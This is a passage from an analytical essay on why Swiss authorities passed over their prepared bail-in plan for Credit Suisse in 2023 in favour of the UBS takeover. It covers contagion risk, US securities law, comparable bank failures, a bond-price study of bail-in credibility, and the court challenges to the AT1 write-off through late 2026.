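The case for the plan starts with the capital it would have created. After a full bail-in, Credit Suisse would have had to lose more than CHF 100 billion before its depositors lost anything. The 44% CET1 ratio depends on risk weights, which customers may not trust, but the unweighted ratio would also have been high. Ammann and colleagues put the bank's actual unweighted ratio at 5.4% at the end of 2022 and 7.6% in March 2023, after the AT1 write-off. Converting the bail-in bonds as well would have raised it to about 16%.

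Critics of the plan point out that Credit Suisse's capital had not stopped customers from leaving before. The bank raised CHF 4 billion in December 2022, and Ammann and colleagues think this may have alarmed people by suggesting that it was short of capital. Its CET1 ratio rose from 12.6% to 14.1% in the last quarter of 2022, largely because the bank shrank as clients withdrew their money. A ratio of 44% might still have reassured customers when 14% did not. Ammann and colleagues also suggest that the old requirements may have been too low to inspire confidence in a crisis.

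The bank would also have had CHF 100 billion of state-guaranteed loans, which would have lasted less than six working days at the pace of Thursday 16 March, when clients withdrew CHF 17.1 billion. A resolution would probably have needed the SNB's other emergency loans as well. For all these loans, the SNB ranked ahead of large depositors in a bankruptcy, so the more the bank borrowed to pay departing clients, the less would have been left to repay those who stayed. The new capital would have made losses seem unlikely, but only to depositors who believed the bank's valuations.

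Tarullo described such plans as credible "in an arithmetic sense" because they provide enough cash to cover the expected withdrawals and enough debt to rebuild the bank's capital. But customers may still leave if they are unsure whether the bank has a future. The bank then loses revenue and has to sell assets at poor prices, and its business can collapse even though it still owns plenty of sound assets.

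Credit Suisse was especially exposed to this. FINMA's plan would have sold or closed most of the investment bank, leaving the group more dependent on managing the money of wealthy clients. Those clients had already lost faith in the bank. According to Ammann and colleagues, clients moved out CHF 123.2 billion of assets in 2022, including CHF 95.7 billion from the wealth management business.

Ammann and colleagues also argue that a bail-in could have made the run worse, because people would not have known in advance which creditors would lose money. They cite Cyprus, where the authorities froze deposits in 2013 until they had settled the terms of a bail-in. The comparison is weak, because large depositors in Cyprus lost money, whereas Credit Suisse had CHF 57 billion of bonds to protect its depositors. But customers may not have understood the difference. The economist Beatrice Weder di Mauro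 observed in *Still Too Big To Fail?* (2024) that many people in Switzerland confused resolution with bankruptcy, or with the emergency plan that would have saved only the Swiss business. Savers who heard on Sunday night that FINMA had taken over Credit Suisse might have withdrawn their money before learning that bondholders would bear losses first.

The events of that Thursday are the closest thing to a test. The bank had announced overnight that it would borrow up to CHF 50 billion from the SNB. Its share price rose by more than 30% during the day, which Ammann and colleagues read as a sign that the loans had a calming effect. Depositors still withdrew more than they had on Wednesday. However, the loans came without the new capital and new managers that a resolution would have provided.

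The other bank failures that spring are not much help either. The FSB noted that a strong buyer or an industry-funded safety net seemed to have been important in calming customers. It left open when a bail-in followed by restructuring could restore trust without a buyer. Although the FSB was confident that the authorities could have carried out the plan, it did not establish that customers would have stayed.

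The plan could also have succeeded if Credit Suisse had used its new capital to cover losses while it sold its businesses one by one. That seems more achievable than a lasting recovery as an independent bank. But enough customers would still have had to stay for the businesses to be worth buying, and no inquiry could show that they would have.

### Would the bail-in have spread panic?

The SNB and the finance ministry feared that a bail-in would set off a wider crisis, and Ammann and colleagues explained how it could have done so. In March 2023, American depositors were moving their money from regional banks to the largest ones. Citigroup received USD 30 billion of new deposits in the last three weeks of the month, and JPMorgan gained USD 37 billion over the first quarter. If a G-SIB like Credit Suisse had then gone into resolution, depositors might have lost confidence in the largest banks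 too. They might also have assumed that FINMA knew of problems at Credit Suisse that had not yet been made public.

The AT1 write-off shows that losses at Credit Suisse could hurt other banks. Weder di Mauro recalls rumours that "Deutsche Bank would be next". On the Friday after the takeover, the cost of insuring Deutsche Bank's debt rose, and the German chancellor felt he had to defend the bank in public. A full bail-in would have imposed losses on CHF 73 billion of AT1 and bail-in bonds, more than four times as much as the write-off alone. The disruption would not necessarily have grown in proportion, because a resolution would have followed the order of losses that investors expected.

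Representatives of 13 large global investors, however, told the FSB in July 2023 that the prevailing expectation had been that Credit Suisse would go into resolution and that its shareholders and bondholders would bear losses in the usual order. They attributed its failure to its own long-standing problems. Most of the Expert Group's interviewees, who included foreign authorities and private institutions, thought a financial crisis much less likely than the SNB and the finance ministry did. The FSB also reported no known retail holders of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds.

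Interviews held four months later are limited evidence of what investors would have done in March. By July, markets were calm and the takeover was complete, so it was easy to describe the failure as an isolated case. Investors may also have remembered their expectations as clearer than they had been. Weder di Mauro thought contagion could have been substantial because investors had not anticipated a bail-in, which contradicts what investors told the FSB.

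Prices from that week are better evidence. The cost of insuring Credit Suisse's debt had risen above 10% a year, so investors saw a real chance of losing money. This supports what the FSB's interviewees said they expected to happen to Credit Suisse. It is weaker evidence of what they would have done with other banks' bonds on Monday morning. An investor who fully expected the bail-in might still have sold those bonds because others were likely to sell.

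Officials on both sides also had reasons to defend their earlier work. Foreign authorities had spent years preparing the resolution, while the SNB and the finance ministry had just decided against it. The Expert Group reported its interviewees' optimism but thought a more pessimistic view was also justifiable.

The two sides may have disagreed less about the likelihood of a crisis than about how much risk to accept. Suppose a bail-in had a 10% chance of causing a crisis that cost Switzerland CHF 146 billion, the lowest estimate that the Finance Delegation cited. The expected cost would be CHF 14.6 billion, more than the state could have lost on its CHF 9 billion guarantee to UBS. At a 2% chance, the expected cost would be about CHF 3 billion. An investor could reasonably call both chances small, but the difference would matter a great deal to a finance minister, and nobody had a reliable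 way that weekend to tell whether the chance was 2% or 10%.

The authorities could have studied the danger earlier. Under the FSB standard, they should consider adverse market conditions when they choose a resolution strategy. Tarullo pointed out that a large bank is much more likely to fail when the whole financial system is under stress. Ammann and colleagues noted that in March 2023 uncertainty about European banks never came close to its 2008 level. They argued that if markets were still too fragile for a bail-in, the regime would rarely be usable. So even if the SNB's fear was well founded, it was a reason to doubt the whole strategy and not only its use that weekend.

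Foreign authorities' views are harder to establish. They told the FSB they had been ready to support the resolution, but Swiss officials believed the foreign authorities wanted a merger and feared a meltdown if Credit Suisse went into "liquidation". The parliamentary committee could not always reconstruct these conversations because officials had arranged them at short notice and did not always keep records. The accounts are compatible if "liquidation" meant bankruptcy, or if foreign officials were willing to support the resolution but preferred a merger. Neither explanation supports the claim that foreign governments ruled the plan out.

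### Was the conversion lawful in the United States?

American investors held a significant share of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds. American securities law applied to those holdings regardless of the bonds' currency or governing law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must register every offer and sale of securities with the SEC unless an exemption applies.

Converting the bonds into shares counts as a sale because the investor gives up one security for another, even though the investor pays no cash and has no choice. Registration is meant to give investors full information about the new shares, which are riskier than the old bonds. It would have required a detailed prospectus, audited accounts showing the effects of the bail-in, and a review by SEC staff, which typically takes months.

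FINMA therefore needed an exemption. The SEC had indicated that the likeliest one for a European open-bank bail-in was section 3(a)(9) of the Act, which has three conditions:

- The company that issued the old bonds must also issue the new shares.
- Only the existing bondholders may receive the shares.
- Nobody may receive a commission for persuading bondholders to take part.

Credit Suisse's plan seems to have fitted these conditions well. Its holding company had issued the bonds and would have issued the shares to the bondholders. Because the exchange was compulsory, there was no reason to pay anyone to promote it.

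But the burden of proof is on the company. Without advance confirmation from the SEC, it usually relies on a written opinion from its American lawyers, which the SEC or a court can still reject. Section 3(a)(9) was not written with bail-in bonds in mind, and no G-SIB had carried out such a conversion, so the lawyers had no close precedent. Weder di Mauro called the SEC "a formidable obstacle". She imagined FINMA announcing the bail-in on Sunday evening and the SEC saying on Monday morning in New York that it needed more time.

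To prevent this, FINMA had spent months discussing the problem with the SEC, Credit Suisse and the bank's American lawyers, and had settled on an approach it expected to comply with both Swiss and American law.

Even with an exemption from registration, American anti-fraud rules would have required the bank to tell investors everything material about the exchange without misleading them. If any of its securities had stayed listed in the United States, the bank would also have had to explain how the resolution affected them and provide updated financial information, such as a balance sheet recalculated to include the bail-in.

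SEC staff told the FSB that compiling all this over a weekend would be difficult, and that banks might have to adapt their computer systems beforehand. Credit Suisse had practised producing accounts quickly, but on 14 March it admitted material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting. Less than a week later, it would have had to publish figures that investors could rely on, knowing that they might sue if the figures were wrong.

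The FSB's finding of no material obstacles sounds too reassuring, since its review also describes the SEC staff's doubts at length. The finding and the doubts are easier to reconcile if an obstacle means something that would have prevented FINMA from acting on Sunday. The American rules were more likely to cause trouble afterwards, through lawsuits or a dispute over the new shares. FINMA accepted that it would have to deal with some remaining legal and operational problems after the order.

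The conversion would therefore probably have been lawful if the bank had made adequate disclosures, but nobody could be certain. The Expert Group identified similar risks in Japan and thought that almost every G-SIB faced the American risk. Switzerland could reduce the uncertainty by preparing well, but not remove it without American help.

### Could FINMA have sold the bank in a resolution?

The authorities treated resolution and the sale to UBS as alternatives. But in principle, FINMA could have combined them by imposing losses on Credit Suisse's investors and then transferring the bank to UBS.

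The bail-in bonds could then have replaced the state's guarantee, which covered up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses. FINMA could have covered losses of that size by writing off about 16% of the CHF 57 billion of bonds.

| | Takeover as it happened | Sale in a resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse's shareholders | Received CHF 3 billion of UBS shares | Nothing |
| AT1 bondholders | Nothing | Nothing |
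| Bail-in bondholders | No loss | A loss of about 16%, if they replaced the state guarantee |
| State guarantee against UBS's losses | Up to CHF 9 billion | None, with the same cushion |
| Consent of Credit Suisse's board | Needed | Not needed |
| Emergency law to avoid a vote by UBS's shareholders | Needed | Needed |
| Large central bank loans | Needed | Probably needed |

FINMA had the legal power to do much of this. The Banking Act let it transfer a failing bank's business to another company or to a bridge bank. But the authorities had not prepared for such a transfer, because they considered a whole G-SIB too large and complex to sell in this way. A buyer needs time to examine the books, several countries' regulators must approve the purchase, and the authority may not find a buyer at all. A plan that relies on UBS to buy Credit Suisse also fails if UBS is unwilling or is in trouble at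 the same time.

These are good reasons to have another plan as well, but they do not explain why nobody prepared a sale during the winter, when the authorities already had UBS in mind. The division of work among the authorities may have contributed. According to the parliamentary committee, the authorities agreed in December 2022 that Credit Suisse had to pursue a sale itself, because FINMA's institutional role did not allow it to approach other banks about a takeover. FINMA drafted the resolution, the bank prepared its own sale under pressure from FINMA, and nobody was responsible for combining the two.

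By the weekend it was probably too late to write off bail-in bonds as part of a sale to UBS. FINMA would have had to decide how much to write off before UBS had properly valued the assets. UBS might have refused the deal if FINMA wrote off too little, and bondholders could have claimed compensation if it wrote off too much. Losses on the bonds might also have caused the contagion that the SNB feared, although a strong buyer would have reassured depositors.

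The Expert Group suggested that a lack of flexibility may have been one reason the authorities did not use the plan. FINMA had prepared only an open-bank bail-in, which has to take effect quickly. With a bridge bank, it might have gained time to negotiate a merger, sell parts of the business to other buyers and reduce the legal risks of the conversion. But a bridge bank would have been a different company from the one that issued the bonds, so its shares would not have met the first condition of section 3(a)(9), and FINMA would have needed another way to comply with American securities law.

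A week earlier, Britain had sold a failing bank in a resolution. The Bank of England had planned to put Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary into an insolvency procedure if it failed, and on Friday 10 March it announced that it intended to do so. The announcement attracted buyers, and by Monday the Bank had used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for GBP 1, wiping out the American parent's shares and its holdings of AT1 and other subordinated debt. The sale was far easier than selling Credit Suisse, because the subsidiary had assets of only GBP 11.6 billion and no critical functions in the British financial system. But the case shows that an authority can abandon its preferred strategy over a weekend and still impose losses in the usual order.

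This gives some support to the complaint by Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, that the Swiss had not followed the playbook. Foreign authorities had spent months helping to prepare the plan, and had reason to expect that Switzerland would use it in the situation it was made for. If foreign authorities lose trust in a bank's home authority, they are more likely to keep the bank's money within their own borders when trouble starts.

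The Swiss reply that the playbook was meant to protect the financial system, and the takeover did that. Markets calmed, customers at home and abroad kept their accounts, and the state ended up making money. Weder di Mauro, who wants bail-ins to become more reliable, agreed that the authorities were right to choose the less risky option while they had one. Given what they knew that weekend, this is a strong defence of their choice between the two options, but it does less to justify having no prepared way to combine them.

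The decision still damaged confidence in the Swiss plans. Shortly after the takeover, the *Financial Times* published a heavily shortened interview with the finance minister, which gave the impression that her government believed the global resolution framework did not work. Several of the Expert Group's interviewees said some foreign supervisors were now less confident that Switzerland could and would resolve UBS. UBS has about CHF 100 billion of bail-in bonds, compared with Credit Suisse's CHF 57 billion, and no Swiss rival is large enough to buy it. Tarullo thought good planning would make a resolution of UBS at least marginally more likely, but he expected the option to still look "somewhere between risky and reckless" in a crisis.

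## Why a ready plan can lose to a rescue: the incentives and the record of other banks

Tarullo predicted that the Swiss would pass over their plan again, however well they prepared it. Officials who carefully compare the downsides of their options can make that choice even if they are not timid and the plan is good.

### A small decision model

Suppose an official has to choose on a Sunday between resolving a bank and rescuing it. Resolution has a certain cost *c*, such as legal work and disrupted business. It also has a probability *p* of ending in a disaster that costs *L*, because the run continues or panic spreads. A rescue costs *R* now and *M* later, because investors who expect another rescue stop penalising badly run banks. The official gives the later cost a weight *d* between 0 and 1, and chooses resolution only if

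*c* + *pL* < *R* + *dM*

The figures below are invented and are in billions of francs. The plan is 90% likely to succeed, so *p*, the chance that it fails, is 10%. Resolution costs 5 for certain, and a disaster costs 150. With a willing buyer, a rescue costs 5 now and 20 later.

| Situation | Resolution | Rescue | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official gives later harm half weight | 5 + 10% × 150 = 20 | 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 | Rescue |
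| The official gives later harm full weight | 20 | 5 + 20 = 25 | Resolution |
| Half weight, no buyer | 20 | 30 + 10 = 40 | Resolution |
| Half weight, no buyer, and the plan is only 75% likely to succeed | 5 + 25% × 150 = 42.5 | 40 | Rescue |

In the first row, the official rejects a plan with a 90% chance of success and would choose it only if that chance were above 93%. The second row has the same costs, but resolution is now cheaper, so the official's choice in the first row costs the country 5 billion in the long run.

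Officials have reasons to give little weight to later harm. If a resolution fails at once, everyone knows who ordered it, but hardly anyone will blame a minister for a rescue if a bank, perhaps in another country, takes reckless risks ten years later. The incentive to avoid resolution is stronger for the first country to try it. Jones (2023), in *Global watchdog reveals tensions at heart of Credit Suisse debacle*, reports that Karin Keller-Sutter was unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank. The FSB thought that a successful resolution could have clearly confirmed to investors that the regime works. Other countries would have shared that benefit, but Switzerland would have carried most of the risk.

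In August 2023 Keller-Sutter called the rescue deal "a bitter pill we had to swallow" (quoted in Böni and Zimmermann).

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Before a crisis, the official wants investors to believe in the plan so that they watch the banks. Once a bank is failing, closer watching can no longer help, and the rescue looks cheaper. A rescue can also make the next resolution more dangerous, because investors who do not expect a bail-in may buy more bail-in bonds than they can afford to lose. This raises *p* or *L* for the next official.

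The model treats the probability of disaster as known. An official who is unsure of it may assume a high figure, because the penalty for underestimating it is much larger than the penalty for overestimating it.

### Without a buyer

If nobody will buy the bank, the state has to take it over and bear all its losses, so the third row of the table raises the immediate cost of a rescue from 5 to 30. The official now prefers resolution, and would even if the chance of disaster were as high as 23%.

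But the lack of a buyer can also make resolution riskier, because nobody can take over the bank if the bail-in fails to stop the run. In the last row, the chance of disaster rises to 25%, and the official chooses a rescue again. UBS may be in this position. It has no possible Swiss buyer, which makes a rescue very expensive, but its size also makes a failed resolution more frightening.

A buyer can also make resolution safer. If an authority imposes losses on investors and then sells the bank, it does not have to persuade customers to trust the bank under its old name. The buyer's demands therefore matter, as does the authority's ability to sell the bank in a resolution.

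### A decade of smaller failures

Cyprus had neither a buyer nor a prepared plan when its two largest banks failed in March 2013. The government and its international lenders first agreed to tax all bank deposits, including insured ones, but parliament rejected the tax. Under a second deal, reached on 25 March, the authorities closed Cyprus Popular Bank, whose uninsured depositors lost most of their money, and eventually turned 47.5% of uninsured deposits at the Bank of Cyprus into shares. The government imposed these losses because it could not afford a rescue. The lenders offered the country up to EUR 10 billion but would not let it spend the money on these two banks.

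Spain's Banco Popular, with EUR 147 billion of assets, is a closer parallel to Credit Suisse. In December 2016 the Single Resolution Board (2017), the EU's resolution authority, adopted a plan for a bail-in at the parent company followed by a restructuring. Like FINMA's planning, it was designed for a bank that failed through a loss of capital. Instead, depositors began to withdraw their money, and by early June 2017 the bank was running out of cash. The board doubted that a bail-in would solve this, partly because the bank had already pledged many of its assets.

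The board dropped the bail-in but still resolved Banco Popular. On 3 June it began looking for a buyer, using the data room from the bank's own failed attempt to sell itself. Two banks looked at the books and one made a binding offer. According to the Spanish authority FROB, a provisional valuation put the bank's worth at between minus EUR 2 billion and minus EUR 8.2 billion. On 7 June the board wiped out the shareholders and the holders of AT1 and Tier 2 bonds, and sold the bank to Santander for EUR 1. Depositors lost nothing and no public money was needed. The investors lost billions, and in November 2023 the EU's General Court ruled against them (Schickler, 2023, *EU court upholds anti-bailout banking rules for Spain's Banco Popular*).

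The authorities used their resolution powers on Banco Popular but abandoned its resolution plan. A consultant quoted by Jones wrongly named it as the only bank whose plan had been used.

Two weeks later the board declined to resolve two banks in north-eastern Italy, Veneto Banca and Banca Popolare di Vicenza, which together had about EUR 62 billion of assets. The Single Resolution Board's *Notice summarising the effects of the decision taken* (2017) explains that other banks could replace Veneto Banca's services, and that its failure was unlikely to do much harm to financial stability. That left Italy to wind up both banks under its ordinary insolvency law.

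Within two days, Italy argued that an ordinary liquidation would be very harmful. The European Commission's *State Aid SA. 45664 (2017/N)* (2017) cites a Bank of Italy estimate that about 55,000 firms could lose EUR 22 billion of credit. The two assessments do not quite contradict each other, because the Bank of Italy was mainly describing damage to the regional economy. But together they let Italy avoid the stricter European resolution rules and still spend public money.

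Italy had given six possible bidders three days to make an offer. Intesa Sanpaolo, the only one to bid for everything on sale, offered EUR 1 on condition that the state covered the costs and most of the risks. The state agreed to pay it up to EUR 4.785 billion in cash and provide up to EUR 12.7 billion in guarantees. The banks' shareholders and subordinated creditors were left in the liquidation, while depositors and senior bondholders took no losses. The Commission thought nobody would have bought the businesses without the state's support.

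Italy had already made letting the banks fail more expensive. In January and April 2017 it agreed to guarantee EUR 10.1 billion of their new bonds, and it would have had to honour those guarantees in a liquidation.

In *Circumvention of EU Law sets a dangerous precedent*, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament objected to the deal. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, denied that Italy had circumvented the rules and said they left room for differences between banking systems, according to ANSA's *EU rules not circumvented for Veneto banks* (2017). She may have been right about the law, but investors in senior bank bonds could still conclude that a government would protect them if it had a willing buyer and a sympathetic reading of the rules.

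In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary lost 30% of its deposits, about GBP 2.9 billion, in one day. The Bank of England dropped its planned insolvency procedure and sold the subsidiary to HSBC, the only bidder that did not ask for public money. According to the Bank of England's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024), the American parent's losses included GBP 322 million of AT1 bonds and GBP 33 million of Tier 2 debt. However, HSBC made its offer conditional on an exemption from the rules that separate retail from investment banking, and the government granted it.

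The FSB found that the American authorities, by contrast, had limited planning information on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, and very little time. No buyer was ready that weekend, so they moved both businesses into bridge banks. They also guaranteed all deposits, including uninsured ones (Tran, 2023, *Bailouts create a moral hazard even if they are justified*). They did not protect shareholders or unsecured bondholders. The deposit insurance agency initially estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost its fund about USD 20 billion, which it would recover from other banks. On 1 May 2023 the agency closed First Republic, a larger bank, and sold it to JPMorgan Chase at an estimated cost to the fund of USD 13 billion.

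| Failure | Prepared strategy | Buyer | Who bore the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest Cypriot banks, 2013 | None | None | Shareholders, bondholders and uninsured depositors |
| Banco Popular, 2017 | Bail-in | Santander, for EUR 1 | Shareholders, AT1 and Tier 2 bondholders |
| Two Veneto banks, 2017 | Ordinary insolvency | Intesa, for EUR 1 and state aid | Shareholders, subordinated creditors and the state |
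| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, March 2023 | Little firm-specific planning | None that weekend | Shareholders, bondholders and the deposit insurance fund |
| Silicon Valley Bank UK, March 2023 | Insolvency procedure | HSBC, for GBP 1 | The American parent |
| Credit Suisse, March 2023 | Bail-in | UBS, for CHF 3 billion and state support | AT1 bondholders and, in part, shareholders |
| First Republic, May 2023 | Little firm-specific planning | JPMorgan Chase | Shareholders, bondholders and the deposit insurance fund |

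These cases are not a proper test of the model, because nobody recorded how likely the officials thought a disaster was or how much weight they gave to later harm. They do suggest that finding a buyer does not have to lead to a rescue. At Banco Popular, Silicon Valley Bank UK and Credit Suisse, the authorities replaced a prepared strategy with a sale. In the first two cases, they still imposed losses in the usual order and spent no public money.

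Size explains part of the difference. Credit Suisse had CHF 531 billion in assets, more than three times as much as Banco Popular, and few buyers could have taken it over without help. But the European and British authorities were also willing to sell a bank in resolution, while FINMA had prepared only a bail-in.

### What investors learned

The later cost of a rescue, *M*, is the hardest part of the model to measure. *The credibility of bail-in* (Di Stefano, Lengwiler and Rishabh, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, is the most detailed attempt so far. It uses the prices of Credit Suisse's bonds to establish what investors expected before the takeover. Just before the final weekend, the bank's bail-in bonds yielded about 21 percentage points more than government bonds. After the announcement, this gap, called the spread, fell to 7 or 8 points. Investors had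 apparently feared a bail-in until the authorities ruled it out.

The main study covers 2,036 bonds from 94 other European banks, in the year before and the year after the takeover. AT1 bondholders lose money if the bank gets into trouble and the authority writes off their bonds. Bail-in bondholders lose money only if the authority then also carries out a bail-in. If bail-in spreads fall by more than AT1 spreads, investors must think a bail-in has become less likely to follow a write-off.

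The table shows the changes six to twelve months after the takeover. The last column is calculated from the other two by dividing the new level of bail-in spreads by the new level of AT1 spreads.

| Region | AT1 spreads | Bail-in bond spreads | Implied change in the chance of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | +11% | −6% | −15% |
| Eurozone | −5% | −13% | −8% |
| United Kingdom | −5% | −14% | −10% |

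These changes are proportional, so if eurozone investors had previously put the chance of a bail-in at 50%, they would now put it at about 46%. Investors became somewhat more confident of a rescue but still thought bail-ins were possible.

Spreads on ordinary senior bonds barely moved, which suggests investors had not simply decided banks were safer. Prices for default insurance support the same conclusion. The extra cost of insuring subordinated debt fell by 11% in the eurozone, 12% in Switzerland and 16% in the United Kingdom, though the Swiss figure covers only two banks.

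Investors also seem to have paid less attention. Di Stefano and colleagues examined 1,035 earnings announcements between 2018 and 2024. Starting a year after the takeover, yields on bail-in bonds moved about a third less on announcement days than before the takeover, and yields on senior bonds moved almost half as much as before.

The timing is a weakness of the study. Bail-in spreads rose slightly in the first month after the takeover and were clearly lower only after six months. Di Stefano and colleagues treat the later figures as investors' settled view because the panic had passed by then, but many other things could have moved bond prices in that time. The study controls for stock market volatility and the general cost of insuring bank debt, which may not capture everything that affects these bonds.

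The results for weaker banks have a similar problem. Bail-in spreads fell by about half a percentage point more at banks with low credit ratings than at banks with high ones. This fits the idea that investors increasingly expected state support, which is worth most to creditors of the weakest banks. But spreads on risky debt also tend to fall most whenever markets recover.

Di Stefano and colleagues also answer the objection that investors may have learned that private buyers can save large banks, so that bail-ins are needed less often. They argue that the takeover was not really private, because UBS tripled its offer as the state raised its guarantee from CHF 5 billion to CHF 9 billion. A bank's size also made no clear difference to how much its bonds gained. If investors had been counting on private takeovers, the bonds of small banks should have gained most, because small banks are easier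 to buy.

Prices cannot show whether investors doubt the authorities' ability to carry out a bail-in or their willingness to do so. Better preparation would reduce doubts about ability by lowering *p*, but it would do little to reduce doubts about willingness if officials still give little weight to later harm.

### The value of an unused plan

The FSB concluded that the resolution regime was sound because it gave the Swiss authorities "an executable alternative" to the solution they preferred. Years of planning had simplified the group's corporate structure and improved its reporting on liquidity and valuation. The FSB thought this had helped the authorities restore confidence even without a resolution. The data room FINMA demanded was part of the preparation for a sale, but the officials who wanted it were already planning for the bank's failure.

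We can also use the model to estimate what the plan is worth as a fallback. Using the same invented figures, suppose that merger talks have a 30% chance of collapsing. Without a plan, the state would then have to nationalise the bank, which would cost 40 billion. With a plan, it could resolve the bank for 20 billion. The plan is therefore worth 6 billion on average (30% of the 20 billion saved), even though the authorities will probably never use it. But if losing the buyer raised the chance of disaster to 25%, the official would choose nationalisation anyway, and the plan would be worth nothing as a fallback. This worry is more than theoretical, because a parliamentary inquiry found that the Swiss authorities had apparently not agreed on a plan B.

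A usable plan can also make a rescue cheaper. A buyer who believes that the authority will otherwise close the bank has less power to demand public money. Before HSBC made its offer for Silicon Valley Bank UK, the Bank of England had announced that it intended to put the bank into insolvency. UBS negotiated with a government that badly wanted to avoid using its resolution plan, and obtained a guarantee. Credit Suisse was much larger, so the comparison is rough, but a government that is known to dislike its own plan will probably pay more for a rescue.

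Critics were unimpressed by the FSB's defence. Arthur Wilmarth, an American law professor, told Jones that Credit Suisse had been "the proving ground" for the regime and that regulators had not trusted it. Arturo Bris, a finance professor at the business school IMD, called the rules "totally useless" in practice because they did not allow for the speed of a banking crisis.

Bris goes too far, since FINMA had an order ready to sign. Wilmarth's criticism is harder to answer. A fallback is valuable if officials would use it when a deal collapses, but the regime was also supposed to make investors watch the banks in ordinary times. They will do that only if they expect losses even when a buyer is available and the state can afford to help.

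## 2023 to late 2026: the courts review the emergency measures

If FINMA had resolved Credit Suisse, investors could have sued for compensation, but no court could have undone the resolution. The measures the authorities improvised in March 2023 had no such protection. Bondholders, shareholders and former managers all challenged them in court. Each group raised a different legal question, so the government's victories over shareholders and managers do not settle whether FINMA could lawfully write off the AT1 bonds.

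### Who could challenge the write-off

About 3,000 bondholders filed some 360 appeals against FINMA's order with the Federal Administrative Court, which reviews the decisions of federal authorities. The court issued its first decision on these appeals on 1 October 2025, in a case brought by three companies that had together held USD 6.4 million of a single AT1 bond. They asked the court to annul the order and restore their bonds.

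FINMA replied that bondholders had no right to appeal. According to the Federal Administrative Court, FINMA described the write-off as a protective measure against insolvency, which creditors cannot challenge under the Banking Act, and said the bond documents had warned investors of this. It also cited a law that excludes appeals against measures protecting the state's fundamental interests. The court ruled that the bondholders could appeal, relying mainly on the right of access to a court in the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

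FINMA had addressed its write-off order to Credit Suisse, which opposed the write-off the day the order was issued. But the bank went to court only over the later order covering its staff awards, and dropped that case in May 2023. UBS took over Credit Suisse's role in the proceedings when the merger closed in June. UBS had gained about CHF 16.5 billion from the write-off and, as finews.asia points out, energetically defended the order that Credit Suisse had tried to prevent. If the bondholders had been unable to appeal, nobody with a reason to challenge the order could have done so.

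### No basis in the contract or the banking law

The judges then examined whether the bond contract allowed the write-off. They read it like any other contract, giving its terms the meaning an investor could reasonably have taken from them and resolving doubts against the party that drafted them. They disregarded the bonds' regulatory purpose.

On this reading, a write-off had to respond to a shortage of capital, and Credit Suisse was not short of capital. The government's dispatch of 29 March 2023 and the parliamentary inquiry had both confirmed that the bank still met its capital requirements that weekend. The court found that the loans had provided cash and the loss guarantee had helped UBS buy the bank, but that neither had been meant to rebuild Credit Suisse's capital. The contract's other definition of a viability event did not help FINMA either, because the bank had not written off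 all the capital instruments that definition covered.

CDBF objects to interpreting unclear terms against the party that drafted them. It argues that this rule suits standard terms that customers cannot negotiate, whereas the investment banks that sell a new bond negotiate its terms and have to make them acceptable to investors. The objection is reasonable, but it does not help FINMA much. The contract required state support that improved the bank's capital adequacy, and that condition would be hard to disregard whoever had drafted the contract.

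The Federal Administrative Court required a clear legal basis in an act of parliament because the write-off seriously interfered with the bondholders' property. FINMA cited article 26 of the Banking Act, which allows protective measures when a bank is close to insolvency, and a general power in the Financial Market Supervision Act. The court held that article 26 dealt with a different matter and was too vague to justify writing off third parties' rights. It rejected the general power for the same reasons.

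### The emergency ordinance

The remaining candidate was article 5a, the sentence that the government had added to its emergency ordinance at eight o'clock that Sunday evening. The court found it too imprecise, because it did not define the conditions under which FINMA could order a write-off. It also found the article unconstitutional on several grounds:

- **Emergency powers.** Parliament had regulated the failure of large banks since 2008, and a run is a normal risk of banking. The government could not use emergency law to set aside "a solution crafted by the democratic legislature precisely for such cases".
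- **Delegation.** The Federal Council had to decide for itself whether the write-off was necessary. It could not leave this to FINMA.
- **Property.** The write-off amounted to an expropriation, for which the constitution requires full compensation.

The judges also quoted Karin Keller-Sutter, who had told the press that the takeover was "a commercial solution". They concluded that the government could not use emergency law to protect one side's interests in a deal between two private companies.

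The argument about parliament's solution matters most for the resolution plan. If it is right, a government with a resolution regime in law has less freedom to improvise than one without. But even resolution would have needed emergency law, to provide the state-guaranteed loans. A court could account for this by letting emergency law fill gaps, such as the missing loans, but not replace rules that parliament had already made about who bears losses.

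The court's objection to delegation looks weaker. It comes from an earlier Supreme Court judgment about FINMA's intervention to save UBS in a conflict with the American authorities. CDBF points out that in that case the government had stayed passive and knowingly let FINMA act. In 2023, by contrast, the government issued an ordinance that tied any write-off to the approval of state-guaranteed loans, then left the decision to FINMA, which knew Credit Suisse's finances best. If ministers had ordered the write-off themselves, critics would probably have accused them of usurping a power that is normally FINMA's.

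Other lawyers share some of these doubts. Chervet and Schank (2026) report in *Notrecht und Rechtsstaat* ("Emergency Law and the Rule of Law") that Swiss legal journals had criticised the decision for months as far too formalistic.

### The appeal

The judgment was a partial decision that annulled FINMA's order but did not decide whether anyone had to restore the bonds. The court also did not rule on the complaint that shareholders were paid while bondholders received nothing. Because it had already found the write-off unlawful for other reasons, it did not need to decide whether creditors rank ahead of shareholders even before a bankruptcy or resolution begins.

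FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. It defended the write-off as part of a package to stabilise Credit Suisse through the merger, which had needed extraordinary state support. It had already argued before the lower court that both supervisory law and emergency law permitted the order, and that the order was proportionate and violated no constitutional rights. The package argument is FINMA's best answer to the judgment, because the loans alone provided only cash and the bank could not have survived that weekend without a stronger owner's capital.

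UBS appealed too (Lindemann, *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, 2026). The Supreme Court then suspended the effect of the lower court's decision, so the bonds will stay at zero until the Supreme Court rules. The lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, had put its other AT1 cases on hold on 22 October 2025 (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). A year later the appeal was still pending, according to *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026), a commentary in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz. No report of a judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

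### Who might have to repay the bondholders

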